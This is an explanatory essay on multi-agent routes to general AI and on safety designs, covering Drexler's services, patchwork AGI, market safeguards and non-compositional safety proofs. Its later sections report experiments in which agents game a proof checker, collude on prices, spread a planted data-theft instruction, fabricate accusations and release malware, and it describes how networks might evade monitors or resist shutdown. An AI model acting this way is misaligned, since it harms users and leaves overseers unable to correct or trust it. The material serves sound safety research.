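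Aguirre hopes enforcement can be less intrusive, because chips could report their own use and stop working unless they have permission to run. He says current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less confident. They expect locks that can withstand a determined government to take two to five years to develop, and would rely on inspectors until then.

Both proposals acknowledge that limits also mean giving up benefits. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that waiting is better because people can still build AGI later, while a catastrophe would be permanent. That is true for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die in the meantime. His stronger reply is that much of the benefit doesn't require huge general systems. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, or roughly $2\times10^{20}$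 FLOP, so a company could train it under MIRI's draft without asking permission.

Aguirre expects people to get even more from specialised tools by combining them into highly capable, general systems, though no single tool would be close to AGI. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that specialised services could together provide what people want from a superintelligence. As such combinations improve, people would give up less under a ban, but safety would depend more on people keeping control of the combined systems.

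## Drexler's proposal to build superintelligence from specialised services

Aguirre's hope that specialised tools could together replace a general superintelligence has roots in a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They argued about whether one machine could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and expected a single project to discover a few deep principles of intelligence and use them to set off an intelligence explosion.

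Hanson thought that intelligence was mostly a huge stock of separate skills and knowledge, and that no project could produce all of it better than everyone else combined. AI developers would therefore buy, sell and copy parts, and a project that refused to trade would fall behind because it would have to reinvent everything. Yudkowsky doubted that machines built on different designs could use each other's parts. If Hanson was right, an economy with many owners would have the abilities that Bostrom later feared in a single machine. Hanson relied mainly on law and trade to keep the peace among those owners. Drexler worked on how to engineer the parts so that people can use them safely.

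### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes AI as a growing set of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a text, planning a route and designing a chip are all services. Drexler calls the full set "comprehensive AI services". The set is comprehensive because it includes services that develop new ones. If a client needs something that no existing system can do, the development services build a system that can. Drexler counts this ability to take on new tasks as general intelligence, even though no single system in the set has it.

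Drexler argues that specialised services could lead to superintelligence by automating AI research. He reasons that AI can gradually automate every human task, including the tasks that make up AI research. One system might search for better training methods while others design chips, write tests or look for faults. Each could be narrow, and their products would speed up the next round of research. Good's feedback loop could therefore run without any machine that redesigns itself. The argument depends on the premise that AI can automate every task, and it does not establish how fast this would happen.

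Drexler does not object to agents as such. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent that provides a service. But he thinks it is unnecessary to build a single agent that can do everything, modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world, because the services could provide anything a customer wanted from it. Together the services would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but its members would be specialists, unlike the people of MegaEarth.

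### Why Drexler expects people to stay in control

Bostrom argued that almost any long-term goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler replies that these reasons disappear when the task is short, even if the system knows a lot. An excellent translation system might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text, so it gains nothing by continuing to exist after that.

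Drexler adds that strong optimisation can make a system safer. A racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that did not make it faster. Similarly, if developers reward a translation system for being quick and cheap as well as accurate, training will tend to remove abilities that translation does not need.

The limits on a system have to cover time, resources and side effects as well as its subject. Drexler recalls a conversation in about 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that a machine aiming to play the best possible game of chess might try to turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. A chess program limited to one computer and one minute per move gains nothing from a plan to acquire more computers, provided that training has given it the limited goal its developers intended.

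A system is also easier for people to check if it stays the same. Human experts learn as they work, but an AI system can be finished software that doesn't learn while in use. Drexler's example is self-driving cars. The manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally, and tests it before sending it to the cars, so the cars run the same version that was tested.

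Finally, services can check one another. One system proposes a plan, and others are rewarded for finding faults in it. The obvious danger is that the critics collude with the proposer to hide those faults. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by using many critics with different training and opposing objectives, erasing their memories between tasks and telling them little about the wider situation. Collusion then fails if even one critic reports the faults.

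Suppose each critic has an 80% chance (invented for this example) of not reporting a dangerous flaw. If five critics decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. With twenty critics it is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. But twenty copies of one critic that receive the same information may all make the same choice, which would leave the chance at 80%. So a group of different systems can be safer than any of its members, but adding copies may not help. The group's safety also depends on someone acting on a lone objection, which takes a lot of effort if critics often raise false alarms.

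### Designing a drone, service by service

Drexler chose engineering design as a test case because it seems to require a dangerous kind of AI. A good design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people. He divides this work among separate services. Designing a drone that carries blood samples between rural clinics can serve as an example.

The clinics tell a conversation service what they need, and it writes a rough description: a small parcel, kept cold, carried 40 kilometres. Another service turns this into exact requirements for weight, range, temperature, noise and cost, and sends unclear points back to the clinics. A third service proposes designs. Simulators estimate how each design would fly, a scoring service compares the results with the requirements, and the loop repeats. Drexler expects the work to be divided more finely in practice, with separate services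 for the electronics and the airframe, for example. A shared library stores good designs for later projects.

Critics then look for faults. One is a model that predicts people's objections, which might include the drone flying low over a school. The clinics choose one of several designs that differ in cost and risk, and a manufacturer builds it. A development service uses reports from real flights to improve the design services.

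Together, these services do what a customer might otherwise ask a superintelligent engineer to do, but none of them has the task of spreading drones across the country or making itself more powerful. The flight simulator, for example, doesn't need any information about clinics.

The service that presents the designs could still manipulate the clinics. Let $V(a)$ be the expected benefit if the client follows advice $a$, let $p(a)$ be the chance that the client follows it, and let $V_0$ be the benefit if the client does nothing. An adviser that developers reward for actual results will maximise

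$$p(a)\,V(a) + (1-p(a))\,V_0$$

Whenever its design is better than nothing, this adviser gains by raising $p(a)$, for example by playing down the noise. Drexler would instead reward the adviser only for $V(a)$, the benefit if the client accepts, so it would gain nothing from persuasion. But he admits that competition can undo this. If clients choose the adviser whose suggestions appeal to them most, the market rewards a high $p(a)$ even though the developers do not.

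Drexler also accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He gives the example of a system with internet access and instructions to maximise the money in certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. He also thinks somebody will probably use the services to build the all-purpose agent he considers unnecessary, unless people actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have used superintelligent services to strengthen their defences.

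Even without such an agent, the services could give the people who direct them a decisive strategic advantage. In Drexler's scheme, people keep control of AI even as it passes the level of ability that Bostrom feared, but very few people may hold that control.

### Whether agents would outcompete services

The objection that agents will drive out safer alternatives is older than Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. First, a tool has to wait for a person, so a trading program that needs approval for its trades will lose money to one that doesn't. Second, acting makes a system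 more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, so even a customer who only wants good answers has a reason to prefer an agent.

Drexler accepts that speed matters for what he calls tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile. In strategy, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options. The United States has spent decades planning a nuclear strategy that allows for a response within minutes. Leaders also like to keep their authority, though they could keep it in name only, like the chief executive in Aguirre's example who always clicks "yes, go ahead".

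Gwern's point about intelligence is less of a problem for Drexler's proposal, which allows agents with limited tasks. For example, a research agent can choose its own experiments within a fixed budget and a deadline of one afternoon. But customers will want longer deadlines. Drexler's argument from short tasks doesn't apply to an agent that runs a project for six months, because that agent has some reason to keep itself working and to secure resources.

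Another objection comes from end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole task, from the raw input to the final result. The system's parts adapt to each other, and no information gets lost at boundaries that a designer drew in the wrong place. By 2019 this method had produced major advances in playing games and controlling simulated bodies. If it works best for every task, one large system that nobody can divide into separate parts will outperform a collection of specialised services.

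Drexler answered that the method works well within a task, but that general ability involves many tasks with different aims. He thought it implausible that the best way to produce witty conversation and skilful driving was to train a single system on rewards for both. Separate training can also cover situations that rarely arise in the task itself. For example, a system that learns only from roads will seldom see a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds.

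He also cites a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and the experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. This is good evidence that dividing labour is efficient, but it does little to show that the approach is safe, because nobody could take out one expert and test it as a separate service with a clear job. The developers trained all the experts together inside one network, and the experts specialised in odd features of grammar and meaning.

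Writing about collectives in 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different problem, which is that the members may have large goals of their own. An accountant has a narrow job but may still want to run the company. Similarly, limiting an AI system to processing invoices doesn't necessarily limit its goals, because its training could have produced much larger ones. If several members shared such a goal, they would also have a motive to collude.

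Drexler anticipates part of this. He argues that learning human skills does not give an AI human goals, and that people assume otherwise because evolution gave humans both. He adds that developers could transfer the useful skills from a risky system into a smaller one that lacks the rest. These arguments are convincing for a program that only translates, but less so for a system that has learned about human ambition from billions of pages, as the most capable AI systems since 2019 have.

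### The forecast and what happened

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, one month after Drexler's report. Later models of this type could each translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, without a separate system for each task. Drexler had written that generality is "a challenge, not a default". He reviewed his forecast four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, acknowledging that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services and that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

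Drexler also reviewed his earlier arguments one by one. He thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents now looked easier to build than he had believed. He found it "far from reassuring" that a model trained to imitate all kinds of people could readily act out the worst kind of agent. But he kept his overall picture because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, which led him to conclude that general ability makes specialisation easier.

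Language models also partly support each side of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In his February 2019 response to Drexler, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson asked whether progress would come in a few big lumps or many small ones. A language model is a big lump, since one training run can underlie thousands of products, and in that respect Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. However, no single project has left all the others behind, and the models needed enormous amounts of data and computing power as well as good ideas, which fits Hanson's view better.

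Gwern's prediction has held up well. Once developers had general models, they gave them tools, ran them in loops and sold them as agents. Developers now also train these agents to delegate to subagents.

Systems of subagents divide work into narrow roles, as Drexler proposed, but the subagents are often copies of the same general model with different instructions, so each keeps that model's broad abilities. Drexler's racing car cannot carry passengers whatever anyone tells it to do. A general model working as a translator, however, may still be able to write an attack on a computer network, and a hidden instruction in the text it is translating might prompt it to do so.

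Developers can still use some of Drexler's safety measures after this change, such as keeping tasks short, restricting access to tools and erasing memories. But they can no longer assume that a subagent lacks an ability merely because its job doesn't call for it. Independent checking is also harder, since critics that began as the same model may share blind spots. Developers can make the critics more diverse through further training, as Drexler suggests in his review, but they would have to test whether this makes the critics' mistakes independent.

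Drexler's forecast about research has proved more accurate. AI now speeds up AI research by taking over many separate tasks within companies, not through a machine rewriting itself in isolation. But general agents do much of this work, whereas he had imagined specialised ones.

### Limiting the agents on purpose

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea for a world that already has capable agents. It proposes "bounded multi-agent systems", in which developers limit each agent and design the connections between agents so that people can inspect them. Developers may limit the data an agent sees, the tools it can use, how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans or how much computing power it gets.

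One of their examples is an office assistant. A single agent should not be able to read private files, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders. With all three abilities, it might follow an instruction hidden on a web page and send the private files to a stranger. Developers can split these abilities among separate agents, but this helps only if they also restrict what the agents can send each other. If the browsing agent can forward any text, it can forward the hidden instruction. This is much less likely if the interface lets it return only specific data, such as a date and a price.

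Hyland and colleagues mainly add a way of governing the parts to Drexler's proposal. Many of Drexler's services were fixed functions that could not negotiate or adapt. Hyland and colleagues assume that the parts will plan and respond to incentives, so developers can borrow from human institutions. Agents could bid for tasks, build reputations, vote or work under contracts. Such institutions would also bring familiar kinds of cheating. For example, a company whose agent has a bad reputation could release a copy of it under a new name.

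According to the safety argument, each task requires a certain level of each ability, such as coding, planning or reasoning, and an ability becomes dangerous above some higher level. A general agent that is good enough for every task will exceed the danger level for many tasks. A team of limited agents could meet the requirements of one task at a time and stay below the danger levels.

Suppose a task needs a score of 0.7 in coding and 0.6 in planning, and either ability becomes dangerous above 0.8. A programmer agent that scores 0.7 in coding and a planner agent that scores 0.6 in planning could do the task together without crossing either threshold. This assumes that a team is no better at coding than its best coder and no better at planning than its best planner. It also assumes that danger comes from too much of a single ability.

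Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. Abilities may combine in other ways, and several modest abilities together may be enough to cause harm, as with the hypothetical pair of systems in which one finds flaws and the other writes attacks. Hyland and colleagues therefore call for an "algebra of agent composition" that would predict what a team can do from its agents and their connections, but nobody has one yet.

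The orchestrator is another weak point. If it needs all the information and every tool to coordinate the others, it becomes the powerful general agent the design was supposed to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting orchestrators to passing on tasks, having several check one another, and referring decisions that affect safety to people. These measures take time and money. Teams of agents do best on work they can divide and do in parallel, but a single agent may do better on a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the earlier ones. Companies therefore have a reason to keep one strong general agent at the centre.

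Developers also have commercial reasons to build general systems, since one product can serve many kinds of customer. Hyland and colleagues admit that agents are already spreading in systems that nobody designed to be bounded. They also leave open whether developers can restrict one ability without the agent making up for it with another, and whether it is more practical to build a limited agent from scratch or to constrain a general one. Constraining a general model is easier for a company that already has one, but the dangerous abilities may remain despite the constraints.

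## The hypothesis that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents

Hyland and colleagues want developers to build teams of limited agents on purpose. Similar teams could form without a plan as companies connect their agents to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear this way. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, a network of agents would have this general ability even though no single agent in it did. The idea draws on Drexler's work on AI services. Drexler hoped people could use such a system safely, but Tomašev and colleagues worry that one could emerge before anyone has prepared for it.

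### How a patchwork could form

The hypothesis starts from the uneven skills of AI models, which may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail at a trivial one. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours, though the best models of 2026 can complete much longer ones.

Cost adds to the unevenness. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers also give agents tools, instructions and procedures for one field, which can make them worse at everything else. As a result, the market is full of agents that are good at different things.

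Shared communication protocols, such as Agent2Agent, let these agents find each other and exchange work even if they come from different developers. An orchestrator can then send each part of a task to whichever agent does it best. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

Their example is a financial analysis of a company. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In the example, none of the four could have produced the analysis alone.

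This is less impressive than it sounds, because B, C and D differ mainly in their tools. One general model could use all three tools, and many commercial agents now have them. Differences in access are harder to remove. One agent might read a hospital's records, while another makes payments from a company's bank account. Even if both run on the same model, neither can do the other's job, and their owners have good reasons not to give one agent both permissions. So a network can combine different kinds of access even when its members have the same skills.

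In that case, though, the general intelligence is already in the model. Single models have improved quickly since 2025, which makes it less likely that the first AGI will be a network. Networks remain a concern, since a group of general agents may be more capable than a single one.

A network may also hire people to do what its agents can't. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

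### Why nobody might notice

A company that builds a single AGI can test it before release. But a network whose members belong to many owners is never released as a whole, so there is no obvious time to test it and nobody responsible for testing it. Each owner sees only a small part of the traffic, and general ability may build up too gradually for there to be a specific moment when it appears.

The change could also be sudden. In an invented example, a project has ten steps and succeeds only if the orchestrator sends every step to the right agent. If the orchestrator chooses correctly 80% of the time, the project succeeds in about 11% of attempts. A new orchestrator that chooses correctly 98% of the time raises this to about 82%, even though the individual agents would score the same on tests.

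Someone might introduce such an orchestrator deliberately, or an automated process might produce it. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might also work without one, if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack. Networks stay sparse while connecting agents is expensive and awkward. If common standards make connecting them nearly free, networks could grow faster than the safeguards.

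Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve many kinds of cognitive tasks that no member can solve alone. Overseers could record the hardest tasks the best groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents exchange work. A cluster that keeps exchanging large amounts of information might be turning into an "intelligence core", especially if it suddenly gets better at solving problems while gathering resources.

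These signs are hard to interpret. The four agents that write a financial report already do something none of them can do alone, so the first sign is of little use until someone decides how broad the abilities must be. Agents may also disappear, reappear as copies or act through subagents, which makes the map less accurate. If agents learn what level triggers an alarm, they may stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers secret and changing them.

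### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in a controlled market, whose design is their first layer of safeguards. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. It might have to deposit money before taking on a risky job, and would lose the deposit if it acted maliciously or negligently. Small fees could discourage agents from flooding the market with requests. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, could slow or halt trading when activity surged.

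The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting manipulation and stopping when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping one agent isn't enough if it has already passed work to others, so the market would have to track delegated tasks. The third layer is monitoring by people and automated systems, along with tests in which experts attack the market. The fourth is outside institutions. The law could hold a group of agents liable as a single body, as it does with companies. Insurers could charge more for risky agents, and regulators could stop any group from gathering too much computing power.

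No layer has to be perfect, but the layers must fail for different reasons, as with Drexler's critics. One persuasive message might fool the agents, the AI judges that check their work and the automated monitors.

The safeguard that would most limit the agents' usefulness is insulation, which means separating the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Complete insulation would give the best protection, but people pay for agents because they affect the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a partly open market, in which overseers watch every channel and people approve outputs before they take effect. A capable network could still escape through any of these channels by producing more requests than people can check, or by manipulating the people who check them.

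Safer agents may also lose business, because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let such agents charge more. But agents already work on the open internet, and it isn't clear why their owners would move them into a controlled market unless the law required it.

### When a group counts as one agent

People say that a company wants to enter a new market, even though its employees may want different things. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when it makes sense to treat a group of AI systems as one agent in this way. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts its behaviour. The members need not have a leader or share a goal.

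Jørgensen and colleagues first define a single agent. Let $U$ be a number that measures how good an outcome is, and let $c$ be the context, which includes the strategies that everyone else follows. In the version they mainly use, a system is an agent with the goal $U$ if in every context it chooses a strategy $s$ such that

$$s \in \arg\max_{s'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s',c}[U]$$

In words, no other strategy would give a better expected outcome in that context. A stone would pass this test if $U$ were the same whatever happened, because every strategy would then be equally good. A non-trivial agent must therefore also behave differently in at least two contexts. A group is a collective agent when a simpler model that replaces several agents with one still represents the causes and effects correctly.

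One of their examples is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. When such a program plays a video game, the actor chooses each move and the critic predicts how many points the move will earn. The actor's goal is to choose the move with the highest prediction, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. Neither part has the goal of earning points. But an accurate critic leads the actor to choose moves that earn points, so the program as a whole acts as though earning points were its goal. Someone who examined the two parts separately could miss this.

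The criterion separates agency from ability. An actor and a critic can form a collective agent that only plays one game, while a market of AI services might do almost anything its customers ordered without pursuing any goal of its own. A network with both general ability and its own goal would be the most worrying, and the criterion could in principle identify one. So far Jørgensen and colleagues have applied it to small cases, such as measuring how far different voting rules turn the voters into one agent. Applying it to an open network would require a causal model of thousands of agents.

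### Groups as a route to superintelligence

If individual agents reach human level, groups of them might go much further. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, treats such groups as one of four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The other three are more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI. The paper defines AGI as roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in about a tenth of the time.

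Even if individual AI systems never get far beyond human level, a large group of them might be superintelligent, like Bostrom's MegaEarth, without containing a single genius. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power and efficiency together grow about tenfold a year. If that continued and all of the growth went into running more agents, a developer with 1,000 human-level agents today would have a million in three years. The agents could also organise themselves in ways people can't. The head of a large company hears from most employees through layers of managers, whereas an AI chief executive could communicate with every worker directly.

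Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- They may run out of money, chips or energy.
- Neural networks may be the wrong design for AGI.
- Research may get harder as people use up the easy discoveries.
- AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- Nobody may be able to test superhuman abilities quickly and reliably enough.
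- Governments or the public may deliberately slow development.

Groups of agents might get around some of these obstacles. Even if no single system could form new concepts, a very large number of them might achieve far more than one. But groups can make the testing problem worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the agents that cheated.

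It is unclear how much identical models gain by working together. Genewein and colleagues note that today's AI groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. They leave open whether a group of copies can produce the abilities that human groups get from real diversity. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers tentative, mixed evidence. In it, 45 agents with identical instructions learned to specialise while looking for flaws in software, but for the same amount of computation they found flaws in the core code about as fast as agents working separately.

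### How groups fail when their members do not

An organisation of AI agents can behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model working alone with copies of the same model working as a consultancy or a software team. In all 12 tasks, business success conflicted with ethics. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations achieved better business results than the single model but behaved less ethically. People also rated 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. The organisations' proposals averaged 0.38 out of 1 for ethics, compared with 0.72 for the single model's.

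The organisations divided the work into narrow parts, and an agent that only had to make financial projections did not consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. But the effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consultancy and in a software task about treating hospital patients, though not in one about recommending news. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap.

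Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on a live internal network of more than 100 agents. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, and each represented a person. They posted in a forum, sent messages, traded goods and rated one another, waking every few minutes to act on their own. In one test, researchers sent an agent a message telling it to hand over private data and pass the message on. The message reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up supporting evidence. Agents that tried to verify a suspicious request by asking others still gave away information, because the attacker controlled the others too.

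An agent that hands over private data because a message tells it to has already failed individually. The network spread the failure and hid its source, since an agent that passed on a request often left no trace of the attacker. Microsoft Research reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious instructions in an earlier simulated market, while even GPT-5 struggled in the network. These are different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network. The agents also developed some resistance. One wrote a popular manifesto about privacy, and others later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before.

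Anthropic experimented mainly with copies of one model, which tended to make the same choices. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their part of a project. The matching names did no damage, but the same tendency overwhelmed a shared job queue. Agents sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In a pricing game, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, the sellers matched each other's prices by watching the public listings.

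Groups also made poor use of what their members knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models only 17% to 36%.

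In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out and spread self-replicating malware. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some, one agent had first won by force. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent winning by force, or never settled.

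### From general to uncontrollable

In all these experiments people could still end the test, and a simple limit on actions stopped the spreading message. The patchwork hypothesis is about ability and does not establish that people would lose control. A network that can do whatever humans routinely do has general intelligence, but so does a large company, and governments can fine, regulate or close companies. Bostrom's threshold is far higher because it requires enough advantage to overcome all opposition.

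Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI. Nobody can fully read what happens inside a large model, but overseers can record, slow or block the messages between agents. They lose this advantage if agents find channels that nobody is watching or write messages that people cannot understand.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe how control could fail. A group of agents that gathered enough money and computing power could outcompete the rest of the market and resist correction. It might also capture the market's central controls, such as the register of identities, and disable them or turn them against people. To do this, the group would need power as well as general ability, and its members would have to keep acting together against the people trying to correct them.

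A network could also be hard to stop even if none of its agents resisted. If it has hundreds of owners in many countries, no one person can shut down the whole network. Suppose every agent shuts down when told to, but first hands its unfinished work to another agent. The work then continues until somebody stops all the agents at once. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does.

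Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also expects groups that escape oversight to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a modest goal needs less help. Anderson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. In the July 2026 incident, the agents kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to a test.

People could also lose control passively, by coming to depend on a network. If it ran a country's payments and deliveries, the authorities might not dare to switch it off even if they were able to.

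## A proof that safe systems can be unsafe in combination

In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (March 2026), Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ proved that two AI systems that cannot reach any forbidden result separately may be able to reach one together. Similarly, two employees who each know only half of the combination to a safe can open it only together. A property is compositional if a whole has it whenever every part does, so Spera's theorem means that safety is not always compositional. This is a reason to doubt that companies can establish safety by assessing one model at a time.

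### Abilities, rules and closure

Spera describes each system by its capability set, a list of what it can do or access, such as reading files or making payments. Rules describe what these capabilities lead to. Each rule has one or more conditions and a result, and it fires only when all its conditions are present, so a rule with ten conditions does not fire when only nine are present.

The closure of a capability set is everything that can be reached from it. The procedure for computing it starts with the set, adds the result of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. Unlike the arbitrary programs in the 2021 containment proof, this procedure always finishes, because the list of abilities is finite. Some results are forbidden, and a capability set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

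The proof needs only two abilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and one forbidden result, $f$. One system has $u_1$ and another has $u_2$. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. For example, $u_1$ could be reading a company's private files, $u_2$ sending messages to outsiders, and $f$ leaking the files. The three closures are:

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\}$$

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\}$$

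$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

Each system is safe alone because the rule never fires. When they work together, both conditions are present and the rule produces $f$. This single counterexample disproves the claim that safe systems always form a safe group.

The same calculation applies to harmless tasks such as booking a trip. Suppose a calendar agent has the traveller's dates ($d$), a search agent can find flights ($s$) and a payment agent can pay ($p$). Dates and flight search together produce an itinerary ($i$), and an itinerary and payment together produce a booking ($b$).

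| Agents | Closure |
|---|---|
| Calendar | $\{d\}$ |
| Search | $\{s\}$ |
| Payment | $\{p\}$ |
| Calendar and search | $\{d, s, i\}$ |
| Calendar and payment | $\{d, p\}$ |
| Search and payment | $\{s, p\}$ |
| All three | $\{d, s, p, i, b\}$ |

Only the three agents together can book the trip. If booking were forbidden, someone who tested every agent and every pair would find nothing wrong.

### When a group is unsafe

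Spera calls a capability set minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one ability would make it safe. In the first example, $\{u_1,u_2\}$ is such a set. If booking a trip were forbidden, $\{d,s,p\}$ would be one too, and so would $\{i,p\}$, because an agent that already has an itinerary only needs to pay.

A group is unsafe exactly when its members' combined abilities include a minimal unsafe set. If they include one, the group can reach whatever that set can reach, because extra abilities never stop a rule from applying. Conversely, if a group is unsafe, we can find a minimal unsafe set by going through its abilities one at a time and discarding each one whose removal leaves the rest unsafe.

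The criterion applies to specialised systems that complement one another. Twenty copies of one system have the same closure as a single copy. Spera's framework doesn't include speed or quantity, so it cannot represent any gain from running copies in parallel.

The criterion also suggests how to make individual checks sufficient. Developers could choose one ability from each minimal unsafe set and ban it in every system, so that no group could assemble a complete set. In the file-leaking example, banning messages to outsiders would be enough, but the company would also lose every harmless use of those messages.

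Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, apply similar reasoning to the loss of control. They worked by hand through a model of five agents that run computing infrastructure, and asked which groups could restart a program after the authorities had lawfully stopped it. No agent could do so alone from the model's normal starting state, but one pair and one group of three could, as could any larger group containing either of them, for a total of 10 of the 31 possible groups. The pair and the group of three share one agent, so taking away that agent's power to restart programs would block every route to a restart in the model.

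Sahoo and Shenk also show that, under rules like these, a group of agents can reach exactly what a single agent with all their permissions could. Dividing permissions among several agents therefore gives no protection by itself. It can help if the rules depend on who is acting, as when a bank requires a second employee to approve a payment. A single agent then can't take both steps, though two working together still can.

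The agents do not have to be active at the same time, because one may change a shared record and another may rely on that change much later. A safety check therefore has to include what earlier agents have left behind. Sahoo and Shenk considered only what one imagined design permits and did not test how real AI agents would behave in it.

### The cost of checking

Testers who don't know the rules have to try out groups and see what happens. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Counting every size from one to ten, there are

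$$2^{10}-1=1{,}023$$

possible groups. With twenty systems, there are more than a million.

Testing only the pairs would take much less work, but it misses some failures. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied updates to an AI agent's memory, instructions and tools. In its simplest example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another adds a bank account that authorised users can access. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

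Zhang and colleagues tested 1,411 pairs of updates in which each update was safe alone, and 43 of the pairs led to unsafe behaviour. They also tested 716 groups of three in which every update and every pair was safe, and 18 of these groups failed when all three updates were active. Nobody had designed the updates to cause harm. The updates were to parts of one agent, so the failure rates may not apply to groups of separate systems. But the experiment shows that real AI software can fail in the way the travel example describes.

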